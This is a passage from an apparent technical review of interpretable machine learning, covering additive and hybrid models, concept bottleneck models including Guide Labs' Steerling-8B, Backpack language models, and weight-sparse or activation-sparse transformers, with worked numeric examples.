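The π terms are GAM curves, and κ is a set of boosted decision trees meant to capture interactions. In one illustration, the model predicts an income of $150,000, of which $40,000 comes from a doctorate, $80,000 from a computer science degree, $20,000 from working in California and $10,000 from κ.

Each training round adjusts the curves while the trees stay fixed, then adds a small tree that fits some of the remaining error. One penalty removes inputs that contribute little, and another keeps the trees small.

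Wang and colleagues use the π-score to measure how much of the model is readable. It is the variation in outcomes that the curves alone explain, divided by the variation that the full model explains. The errors in the next table are relative to always predicting the average, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. The black box is XGBoost, a standard method for boosted trees.

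| Data | GAM | EBM | PIE | XGBoost | π-score of PIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.076 | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| Wine quality | 0.675 | 0.543 | 0.519 | 0.499 | 0.68 |
| Protein structure | 0.681 | 0.495 | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.48 |
| Energy use | 0.833 | 0.653 | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.20 |

PIE came close to XGBoost's performance on all four datasets, but how much of that performance came from the readable part varied widely. On the energy data, the curves alone explained 11 per cent of the variation and the full model explained 55 per cent, so the opaque part accounted for most of what the model explained.

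The opaque part can also capture effects that a curve could have shown. When Wang and colleagues limited the model to eight inputs on power-grid data, the error stayed at 0.045, but the π-score fell from 0.82 to 0.33. The trees were evidently capturing much of what the curves had captured before, so κ does not measure only interaction.

Wang and colleagues also asked 57 people, mostly students of analytical subjects, how easy several models were to understand. A PIE model with six curves and a 10 per cent opaque share scored about as well as a linear model with seven inputs, and better than one with 14. Ratings fell when the opaque share rose to 40 per cent. Participants rated how easy the models seemed, but did not have to predict their outputs.

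Hybrid rule sets divide the cases instead. In the design of Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, a case that matches any rule in a positive set gets the answer "yes". If it matches none of those but does match a rule in a negative set, it gets "no". The black box decides the rest. Transparency is the percentage of cases that the rules decide, and training minimises

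error + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × (share of cases that the rules decide)

Suppose θ₁ is 0.01 and θ₂ is 0.2. A new rule that decides another 10 per cent of cases brings a penalty of 0.01 and a reward of 0.02, so it is worth adding as long as it raises the error by less than one percentage point.

Wang looked for the highest transparency possible without losing accuracy. It was about 90 per cent for credit-card default, between 65 and 82 per cent for reoffending, and only 10 to 26 per cent for the readmission of patients with diabetes. In a survey of young people exposed to violence, a single rule decided 78 per cent of cases, and accuracy began to drop quickly past about 70 per cent transparency. The loss of accuracy can be much larger. On medical crowdfunding appeals, rules that used only information available at launch decided 82 per cent of cases, but accuracy was 77 per cent, against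 96 per cent for a neural network that also used the first week's activity.

A hybrid rule set gives a full, exact explanation for the cases its rules decide and none for the others, which are likely to include the unusual cases that people most want explained. A PIE model instead gives everyone a partial explanation.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin's evidence that readable models can compete with opaque ones comes largely from applied work. In a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set, and engineers who could read the models helped correct the data. At the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, Bruce Hoadley found that an additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. An additive model also won a prize in the company's 2018 competition, whose organisers had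 asked for black boxes with explanations.

In controlled comparisons, the accuracy lost by restricting the formula depended on the data. On bike rental records, Koike measured a typical error of 99.8 for an EBM without pairwise terms, 49.4 with them and 40.6 for XGBoost. Interactions probably matter a great deal in that data, as they would if rush hours occurred only on working days. On a diabetes data set, the EBM did slightly better than XGBoost even without pairwise terms.

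*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test built from 51 data sets, selected by hand from 1,053. It rates models by Elo, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win in about 91 per cent of comparisons. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. The next table gives some of the ratings that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports for 99 entries. Its last column shows the percentage by which the best entry's error is below the model's, averaged over data sets, as defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026).

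| Model | Type | Elo | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained network | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |

The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM about 71 per cent of the time, but usually not by much. Based on the last column, if the best error on a data set were 100, LightGBM's would be roughly 121, the EBM's 126 and Kumo-Tabular's about 105. Kumo-Tabular belongs to a newer group of networks that learn from huge numbers of tables in advance and then predict from a new table's labelled rows without further training. The EBM's rating is for an average of several fitted versions, which is harder to interpret than a single version. A tuned EBM without this averaging scored 1,220.

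These results count against the strongest form of Rudin's claim. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems and could not do so. Pretrained networks now clearly lead TabArena, where most tasks are probably noisy because it leaves out images and artificially generated data. They also do well in credit scoring, one of Rudin's main examples. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the pretrained network TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets. That comparison included no additive model, and a win may be too small to matter to a lender. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that a readable model will match the best black box on noisy tabular data. Someone has to train both and compare them, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

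Some of the new methods may also help readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of a GAM in a single pass.

Defenders of black boxes can also reply by measuring how wrong the explanations are. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a GAM scored 0.900. The study then turned explanations of the black box into a separate predictor, which was almost as accurate as the black box. This answers Rudin's objection if the purpose is to learn the general pattern in the data, but it doesn't help a defendant whose own explanation may be wrong.

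### Images and text

All these formulas need inputs that mean something on their own, such as age. The brightness of one pixel does not. If a dog moves slightly to the left in a photograph, thousands of pixels change but the right answer stays the same, so a curve for any one pixel would be useless. Rudin accepts that sparsity among pixels makes no sense.

Recording which words occur turns text into usable inputs. Wang did this for Yelp reviews, and lists of positive and negative words classified 43 per cent of them as accurately as a neural network. But such lists ignore word order, so "not good" and "good" both match a rule for "good".

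For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head or throat of a known sparrow, and add up the similarities. A person can see which parts matched and how much each match counted. But the similarities come from the layers of a deep network, which remain as hard to read as before.

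## The case for routing predictions through named concepts

People can understand a weight for "has a red wing", whereas a curve showing how one pixel affects the prediction is useless to them. Concept bottleneck models therefore use an opaque neural network to turn the picture into such named properties, or concepts, and then compute the answer only from those.

### The 2020 concept bottleneck model

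Researchers tried such designs for recognising faces and animals around 2009, but networks that went straight from picture to answer soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks. One of their models graded knee arthritis from x-rays, using ten clinical measures such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes. Both have the form

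ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into concept values and f turns those values into the answer. To convert an ordinary network, a designer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept. Every training example then needs concept labels as well as the right answer, and training minimises two losses together:

(error in the answer) + λ × (total error in the concepts)

In joint training, a large λ keeps the units close to their labels, while a small λ lets them move away from them if that improves the answer. In sequential training, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use.

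| Training | X-ray error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, where radiologists use the same ten measures to assign the grade. It made them somewhat worse on the birds, though joint training recovered most of the loss.

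If the model reports a bone spur but a radiologist can see that it is a flaw in the image, the radiologist can set the value to zero, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the labels in the data set. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The correction changes a variable in the model, so it can help even if the concept doesn't cause the disease. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but if it usually accompanies arthritis, its true value still improves the prediction.

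Corrections do not always help. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, substituting the true values made the x-ray grades slightly worse, because the units no longer matched their labels well. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, since f had learned from correct values. Corrections were also less effective when a readable linear formula replaced the small three-layer network that the x-ray models used for f, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) instead approximate f with a sum of small decision trees. The trees show which combinations of concepts matter for a given case, so someone with time to check only a few concepts knows which to check first.

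These experiments assume that the person correcting the model is right. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which describes a classifier that reads a written caption of each image, makes a stronger assumption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the classifier most often got wrong, but the experimenters took that concept from the correct class. The result shows that the classifier responds to edits, but gives little evidence of how often a user who did not know the answer would pick a helpful edit.

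Concepts can also protect a model from misleading cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so that attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, and a bottleneck model is less likely to associate it with one of them.

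### What a strict bottleneck leaves out

If two species had the same 112 attributes, no f could tell them apart, even if the photograph clearly showed the difference. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) calls such a concept set incomplete. The problem is far worse in language, where a list of topics might make "yeast" a likely next word but cannot determine whether the next word should be "a" or "the".

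A narrow bottleneck also encourages leakage, because training pushes the concept units to encode useful information that their labels do not cover. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes two remedies that carry this information outside the labelled concepts. Designers can add unlabelled units to the bottleneck, or they can give the final stage the input as well as the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls such bypasses pragmatic responses to incomplete concept labels. Gao and colleagues describe a third remedy, which is to represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number so that it can express finer differences in meaning.

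Koh and colleagues had already seen that a side channel can make corrections to the labelled concepts less effective. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to zero while the side channel still carries signs of a spur, the predicted grade may hardly change. Designers therefore try to keep the labelled concepts out of the side channel. CB-LLM, a concept bottleneck language model that Gao and colleagues survey, does this with adversarial training. One component learns to detect the concepts in the side channel, while the rest of the model learns to make them undetectable.

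Such methods are hard to evaluate. If the concepts are complete, the side channel has nothing to add, so a method that simply emptied it would look perfect. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* therefore recommends testing on incomplete concept sets, where emptying the channel would also remove information that the task needs.

A concept bottleneck for generating images or text has the same gap. In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues proposed one with a channel for known concepts, another for unknown concepts, and a penalty for overlap between them. Ismail later led the design of Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter language model in which Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs applied the idea on a large scale.

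### A library of 33,732 labels

The bird attributes came with the data set, but no comparable list of concepts existed for the text that language models learn from. Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas.

It began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model tagged every chunk with its topics, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Many were near-duplicates, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog".

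Atlas then turned each distinct tag into a vector and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters. A language model scored how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and Atlas discarded about 17,000 low-scoring clusters. The language model gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. Atlas then repeatedly merged similar clusters, leaving about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added 126 labels from fixed lists, mostly for tone and references to demographic groups, bringing the total to 33,732. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the library, which reflects the documents rather than a judgement about what matters.

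Finally, Guide Labs trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it over the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks. Its labels are rougher than the originals. A language model rated the new labels 2.94 on average, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the tags, on a scale where 2 means a concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present. Steerling was trained on the rougher labels, so its "bread baking" variable learned to track what the labelling model called bread baking.

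The names could still have been fluent labels for meaningless clusters. Madsen and colleagues designed their human study of the labels to rule this out. They picked the words that annotators saw for each concept by the ratio

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "yeast" makes up 0.2 per cent of the words in chunks about bread baking and 0.001 per cent of words overall, its lift is 200. Nine annotators together tried to name 100 concepts from these word lists alone. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, a borderline one in 27 per cent, and no clear concept in 17 per cent.

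In the blind ratings that followed, the machine's names scored higher than the human ones, by about 0.2 points for the least coherent word lists and about 0.5 for the others. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the names describe real patterns, because a model that invented plausible names for anything should do equally well on incoherent lists. The evidence is encouraging, but the ratings covered only about one concept in a thousand, and Madsen and colleagues accept that the study validates the naming method rather than each name.

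### From hidden state to output score

Steerling generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts as a row of blanks, which the model fills in over many passes. At each position, an ordinary model would score tokens directly from the final hidden state *h*. Steerling first splits *h* into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, comes from the labelled concepts. A small network takes *h* as input and gives each concept *i* an activation *kᵢ* between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a fixed vector *Kᵢ*, learned in training, and k̂ is the sum of the products *kᵢKᵢ*. The unknown part, û, works the same way with 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The remainder, ε, is the rest of *h*. In the final stages of training, Guide Labs limited each position to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones, so a person has at most 160 to inspect per position.

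The score of token *y* is then an exact sum:

logit of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where *W_y* is the token's row of output weights. Because k̂ and û are themselves sums, every concept has its own term.

Suppose Steerling is filling in a blank in a bread recipe. Its real hidden state *h* has 4,096 numbers, but this example uses only two, (2, 1). The output weights are (1, 2) for "yeast" and (2, −1) for "flour".

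| Part | Activation × vector | Result | Adds to "yeast" | Adds to "flour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bread baking" | 0.9 × (1.0, 0.5) | (0.90, 0.45) | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| "Fermentation" | 0.5 × (0.4, 0.8) | (0.20, 0.40) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| An unknown concept | 0.8 × (0.5, 0.25) | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Remainder | | (0.50, −0.05) | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Total | | (2.00, 1.00) | 4.00 | 3.00 |

"Yeast" scores 1 point higher than "flour", which makes it about 2.7 times as likely. "Bread baking" contributes most to the score of "yeast", but it contributes nearly as much to the score of "flour". "Fermentation" contributes 1.00 to "yeast" and nothing to "flour", so it explains more of the difference. A list of the largest contributions to a single score could therefore mislead someone who wanted to know why the model ranked that token above another.

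The sum is exact because the remainder is defined to make it so. If the "bread baking" variable failed and gave an activation of 0, the remainder would become (1.40, 0.40) and add 2.20 to "yeast", and the total would still be 4.00. An exact sum therefore doesn't show whether the concepts are any good.

Guide Labs tried removing the remainder from a smaller model, which forced everything through the concepts. That model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the version with a remainder. Guide Labs kept the remainder and relied on training to limit its role.

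### Four losses

The main loss is the usual one for this type of language model. Training replaces some tokens with blanks and penalises the model for giving the original tokens low probabilities.

The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so Steerling combines the activations at the blanked positions into one probability:

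1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If "bread baking" has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three positions, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.78. One high activation is enough to satisfy the label, so the model can learn where in the chunk the concept belongs. The loss also penalises high activations for concepts not in the chunk's labels.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent the part of *h* that the labelled ones miss. Suppose the recipe is labelled with both "bread baking" and "fermentation". At full activation, their vectors add up to (1.4, 1.3). Subtracting this from *h* leaves (0.6, −0.3) as the target for the unknown part. The unknown part is actually (0.4, 0.2), so the squared error is 0.2² + 0.5², or 0.29. The error would be zero if the known and unknown parts added up exactly to *h*.

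The independence loss penalises the known and unknown parts when they rise and fall together across tokens. Without it, an unknown concept could duplicate "bread baking" and take over some of its contribution. The penalty detects only linear relationships. This suits a model that adds its parts together, but the penalty could miss a more complicated dependence. This loss and the reconstruction loss adjust only the network that computes the unknown part, so the labelled concepts do not change to fit the unknown ones.

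In the main training run, Guide Labs gave all four losses equal weight. It also switched off the remainder at random, 10 per cent of the time at first and 30 per cent later, to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

### True labels early in training

At the start of training, the predicted activations are close to noise, and the main loss might also push them towards leakage, so Steerling uses the true labels at first. In the recipe, it would add (1.4, 1.3) to the sum instead of the predicted (1.1, 0.85).

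This resembles Koh and colleagues' independent training, in which the final stage always learns from true values. But nobody supplies concept labels when a language model is used, so Steerling must also learn to work from its own predictions. The chance of using true labels fell from 100 to 50 per cent during the first half of the 1.2-trillion-token main run, then to zero over a final 150 billion tokens. For the unknown concepts, which have no labels, training used the same method with the reconstruction target in place of true values.

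When a model stops using true labels during training seems to matter. Guide Labs compared versions using an automated rating, from 1 to 5, of how well each concept's name matches the tokens the concept promotes. The rating stalled at about 2.6 in a smaller model that stopped using true labels during the main run, but reached 3.7 in a version that kept using them half the time. The two versions were about equally good at language. Steerling stopped using true labels only at the end, and its rating stayed at about 3.8. The model can apparently do without the labels once its vectors have acquired their meanings from them.

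### Why not explain the model afterwards?

Guide Labs' central argument is that nothing in ordinary training makes a network organise itself in a way that people can describe. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, illustrates this with a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the map researchers reconstructed from it had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist. Nobody could have found a sensible map inside the network, because training never produced one.

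Explanations made afterwards can also look convincing when they are worthless. Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, tested fifteen methods for highlighting the important parts of an image. The methods still produced plausible pictures when the network's last layer held random numbers. Adebayo cites a similar result for sparse autoencoders, the most common type of feature dictionary. Versions with random parts matched fully trained ones on several standard tests, and training the same autoencoder twice produced different sets of features.

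Another argument starts from the Rashomon effect, the abundance of equally accurate models. Rudin takes it as a reason to expect that at least one of them is readable, but Madsen and colleagues see a problem for explanation, because two such models can have opposite explanations for the same prediction, and chance decides which model training produces. They propose fixing the list of concepts and the method of adding them up before training begins. Two versions of Steerling could still give "fermentation" different weights in the same sentence, but both would have a "fermentation" variable, so a person could at least compare them.

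Koh and colleagues offer direct evidence that training a model on concepts makes them easier to read. Probes trained to find the bird attributes in an ordinary network were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models' own concept values. Building the concepts in also gives a person a known place to intervene, whereas steering an ordinary model requires first estimating which direction in its activations represents the concept.

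These arguments are strongest against methods that fit a second model or rely on correlations. They are weaker against experiments that switch a network's own neurons on and off, because those neurons are as much a part of the computation as Steerling's concepts are. Steerling also needs some explanation after training. It has three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, and somebody has to examine them and decide what they mean. Adebayo reports that one represents British spelling and another represents "you" in six languages. Changing either concept changes the output, but its name is an interpretation added afterwards, as it would be for a feature in an ordinary network.

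The same is partly true of Steerling's other explanations. It shows which input words mattered using integrated gradients, an established method that moves each word step by step from a neutral starting point to its real value and adds up the effect on the output. Most models have no natural starting point, but Steerling can start from a blank because it has learned what a blank means. This is an improvement, although the steps in between mix a blank with a word, which never happens in training. Steerling can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output. Adebayo writes that these texts "drove" the output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity and say they do not measure influence.

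### Backpack language models

A sum can be just as explicit without any labels. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give each word 16 "sense vectors" that stay the same in every context. The model represents its next prediction as a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

o = Σ (weight of the sense) × (sense vector)

A transformer computes the weights from the whole text, and they are never negative. One more multiplication turns *o* into the logits, so each sense promotes the same tokens wherever it appears and only the strength varies. One sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", another promotes "replication" and "citation", and a third promotes "settled".

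The senses supply the entire output, so there is no remainder. But their meanings emerged as the model learned to predict text, rather than being chosen in advance, and Hewitt and colleagues interpreted them afterwards by listing the tokens that each sense promotes. Some lists are easy to name, such as the one for a sense that tends to complete common phrases, turning "pizza" into "pizza cutter". Others are hard to name, such as the one for another sense of "science", which promotes "religion", "hydra" and the fragment "rology". The transformer that sets the weight of each sense is an ordinary opaque network, so a person can see that the "settled" sense of "science" raised a token's score but not why the model gave that sense so much weight.

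## The case for training sparse networks

Steerling and the Backpack models make the last step of a prediction readable but leave an ordinary transformer underneath. Advocates of sparse training want to change that transformer. If its residual stream holds 2,048 numbers, or channels, each neuron reads from and writes to all of them, so studying one neuron means examining 4,096 weights. Ordinary training also allows the network to spread one concept over hundreds of channels.

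Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train language models in which almost every weight is zero. A neuron that can use only a few channels is less able to mix unrelated concepts, and a person can follow its few connections one by one. Circuits in a sparse model also consist of the model's own weights, so they avoid the errors that a feature dictionary can introduce.

Other designers leave the weights dense and limit how many units can be active at once. This makes it easier to tell when a unit matters, whereas sparse weights make it easier to see what the unit is connected to.

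### Holding weights at zero

OpenAI trained its models, which have roughly the architecture of GPT-2, on 35 billion tokens of Python code written by larger language models. Some of this code was deliberately simple and repetitive.

Training starts with a dense network. After every update, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps shrinks steadily over the first half of training. Later updates can still change a zeroed weight, so a useful connection can return if its weight moves further from zero than one of those kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

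Designers can also widen the network without adding connections, so each neuron has fewer. Wider models with the same number of non-zero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

One component stays dense. It is a table that adds a fixed amount to each token's logit depending only on the preceding token. A person can read this table directly, and with it the sparse weights do not have to memorise common token pairs.

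### Twenty tasks and a pruning procedure

A sparse model can still have millions of non-zero weights, so Gao and colleagues looked for the few that matter for a given behaviour. They used 20 programming tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list.

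A pruning procedure then searches for the smallest circuit that can do the task. It gives every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Gradient training can't adjust a switch directly, because a switch has no intermediate positions. The procedure instead gives each node an adjustable score, turns the node on when its score is positive, and calculates the updates as if the jump from off to on were a smooth curve. It minimises

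(error on the task) + k × (number of nodes left on)

where *k* sets how strongly the procedure favours small circuits. The finished circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the nodes in a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed, so the model needed those nodes. Drori, who has trained similar models, disputes that pruned circuits work the same way as the full model.

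The counting method may account for part of the sixteenfold difference. The procedure removes nodes but not individual edges, so ten channels and ten neurons in a dense model would have 100 edges between them, even if most of those edges barely affected the result.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The simplest published circuit handles quotation marks. It depends on an attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value at each token. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and gives a larger share of its attention to those that match better. Its output is the sum of all these tokens' values, weighted by those shares.

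In this task, the opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, either `("` or `('`. Four components do most of the work:

- A "quote detector" neuron in the first MLP layer has a positive activation on both tokens.
- A "quote type classifier" neuron in the same layer is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.
- A key channel in a later attention head reads from the detector.
- A value channel in the same head reads from the classifier.

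At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to whichever token has a large key. If the query is 2, and the key is 4 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens, the scores are 8 and 0. The opening quote receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + 10) of the attention, or more than 99 per cent. The head copies that token's value to the end of the string. A positive value raises the logit of the double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

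The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues also tested one of their simplifications, fixing the query at a constant, on general training data. This did only 18 per cent as much damage as deleting the query, so the constant is a good but inexact approximation.

The circuit uses 9 of the four components' 41 edges. The diagram therefore fully describes how the pruned model closes strings, but only partly describes what those components do in the whole model.

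### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

The circuit for nested lists led to a more demanding test. One attention channel is active on opening brackets. A head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, so its average of that channel is roughly the proportion of tokens that are opening brackets. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model closes two lists if the average is high enough.

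Averaging is a poor way to count because the result depends on the list's length. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 10 tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list of the same length gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model makes this mistake on long lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. These results support the reading more strongly than the circuit's size does, because the reading correctly predicted errors that nobody had used to find the circuit.

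The account of this circuit is less complete than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out another 59 units with 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues describe a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set, as only "partially interpretable". In their more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

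### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models need far more computing power than dense ones of equal ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to replace the most capable models. They propose using sparse models to study existing dense ones.

They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a bridge before every attention layer and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation. They also run hybrids, in which the computation starts in one model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other, and penalise any difference between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's.

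To test the bridges, the researchers chose a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes the two types of quotation mark. For a double-quoted string, they worked out the change that would make the channel behave as it does for a single-quoted one. A bridge converted this into a change to the dense model's activations, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

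The sparse model's channels and connections are readable, but the dense model's weights are as hard to read as before. The tests show that certain changes to the dense model's activations have the expected effect, which could be true even if it reached its answers by different steps from the sparse model. The tests also covered only two behaviours in one four-layer model.

### Can single weights be described?

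In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a short description that holds over the whole training distribution, not just on one task.

For each weight in a random sample from the MLP layers, their program sets the weight to zero and records how much the model's predictions change at every token. A language model then looks at the tokens where the change was largest and writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

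The program scores each rule with two further runs. In one, it restores the weight only where the rule applies, and the share of the damage that this repairs is the rule's recovery. In the other, it restores the weight only where the rule does not apply, and the share repaired is the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose deleting a weight raises the model's loss by 0.00040. If restoring it at "import" and "from" cuts the increase to 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.00036, the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.9, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that applied to every token would score a perfect 1 without revealing anything, so the researchers reject rules that apply to more than half of tokens. A rule that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

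A rule may also fit chance patterns in the text it was based on. The researchers therefore tested every chosen rule on new text, then on ten more samples to check whether its average score was reliably high. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Original text | New text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
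| Sparse model of children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models Drori trained provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a data set. On the strictest test, the sparse one had about six times as many describable weights as the other. OpenAI's model did better still, but its text was Python, which may suit rules about particular tokens. The paper's abstract gives a more generous range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models.

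Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as trivially interpretable and conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation. This is correct but not very informative. A matrix of a million weights that is 99 per cent sparse has 10,000 non-zero weights, and at OpenAI's rate only about 1,500 of those would have a reliable description. The describable weights do tend to matter more. Among the weights whose removal did the most damage, about a quarter had a reliable description in the sparse models.

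Individual weights can also show detail about a neuron that its activation doesn't show. One neuron in OpenAI's model is active on numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for verbs of speech. Some of its weights raise its activation on words such as "whispered", while others lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed".

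The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They can refer only to the current token and the eight on either side of it, so a weight that responded to any mention of a person would probably fail. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, letting rules look back up to eight tokens, instead of using only the current one, raised the best score from −0.98 to 0.83. Changing the language model that writes the rules also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

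### An early attempt to quiet neurons

Researchers at Anthropic had tried to make neurons more readable three years before OpenAI's work, without removing any connections. Their earlier studies had made little progress with MLP layers, according to the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, therefore replaced the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation with

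SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax function converts the inputs of all the neurons in a layer into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger inputs. Each input is then multiplied by its share. If two neurons have inputs of 4 and 1, their shares are 0.95 and 0.05, so their activations are 3.8 and 0.05. If four neurons each have an input of 1, each keeps only a quarter of it. Features that belong to one neuron therefore keep more of their value than features spread across many.

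In blinded experiments, people found recognisable concepts in a larger fraction of neurons, and the models performed about as well as before. But Elhage and colleagues found evidence that SoLU might make some features more readable by "hiding" others. They suspected that many features the models needed to perform well still did not correspond to single neurons and had become even harder to interpret. *Interpretability isn't free* takes this as a hint that part of the problem may be insoluble.

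The warning applies to any design whose success is measured by its readable units. The proportion of readable neurons can rise while the rest become less readable. SoLU allows this because it shrinks weak activations without reducing them to zero.

### Eight active neurons per layer

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues removes weak activations completely. Each of its MLP layers computes

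MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

*V_in* holds the neurons' incoming weights. ReLU sets negative results to zero, and TopK then sets all but the *K* largest to zero. *V_out* holds the vector that each neuron writes to the residual stream. In the main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons, and at most eight are active on any token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, each multiplied by one number. Each neuron can specialise because there are so many neurons and so few can be active at once.

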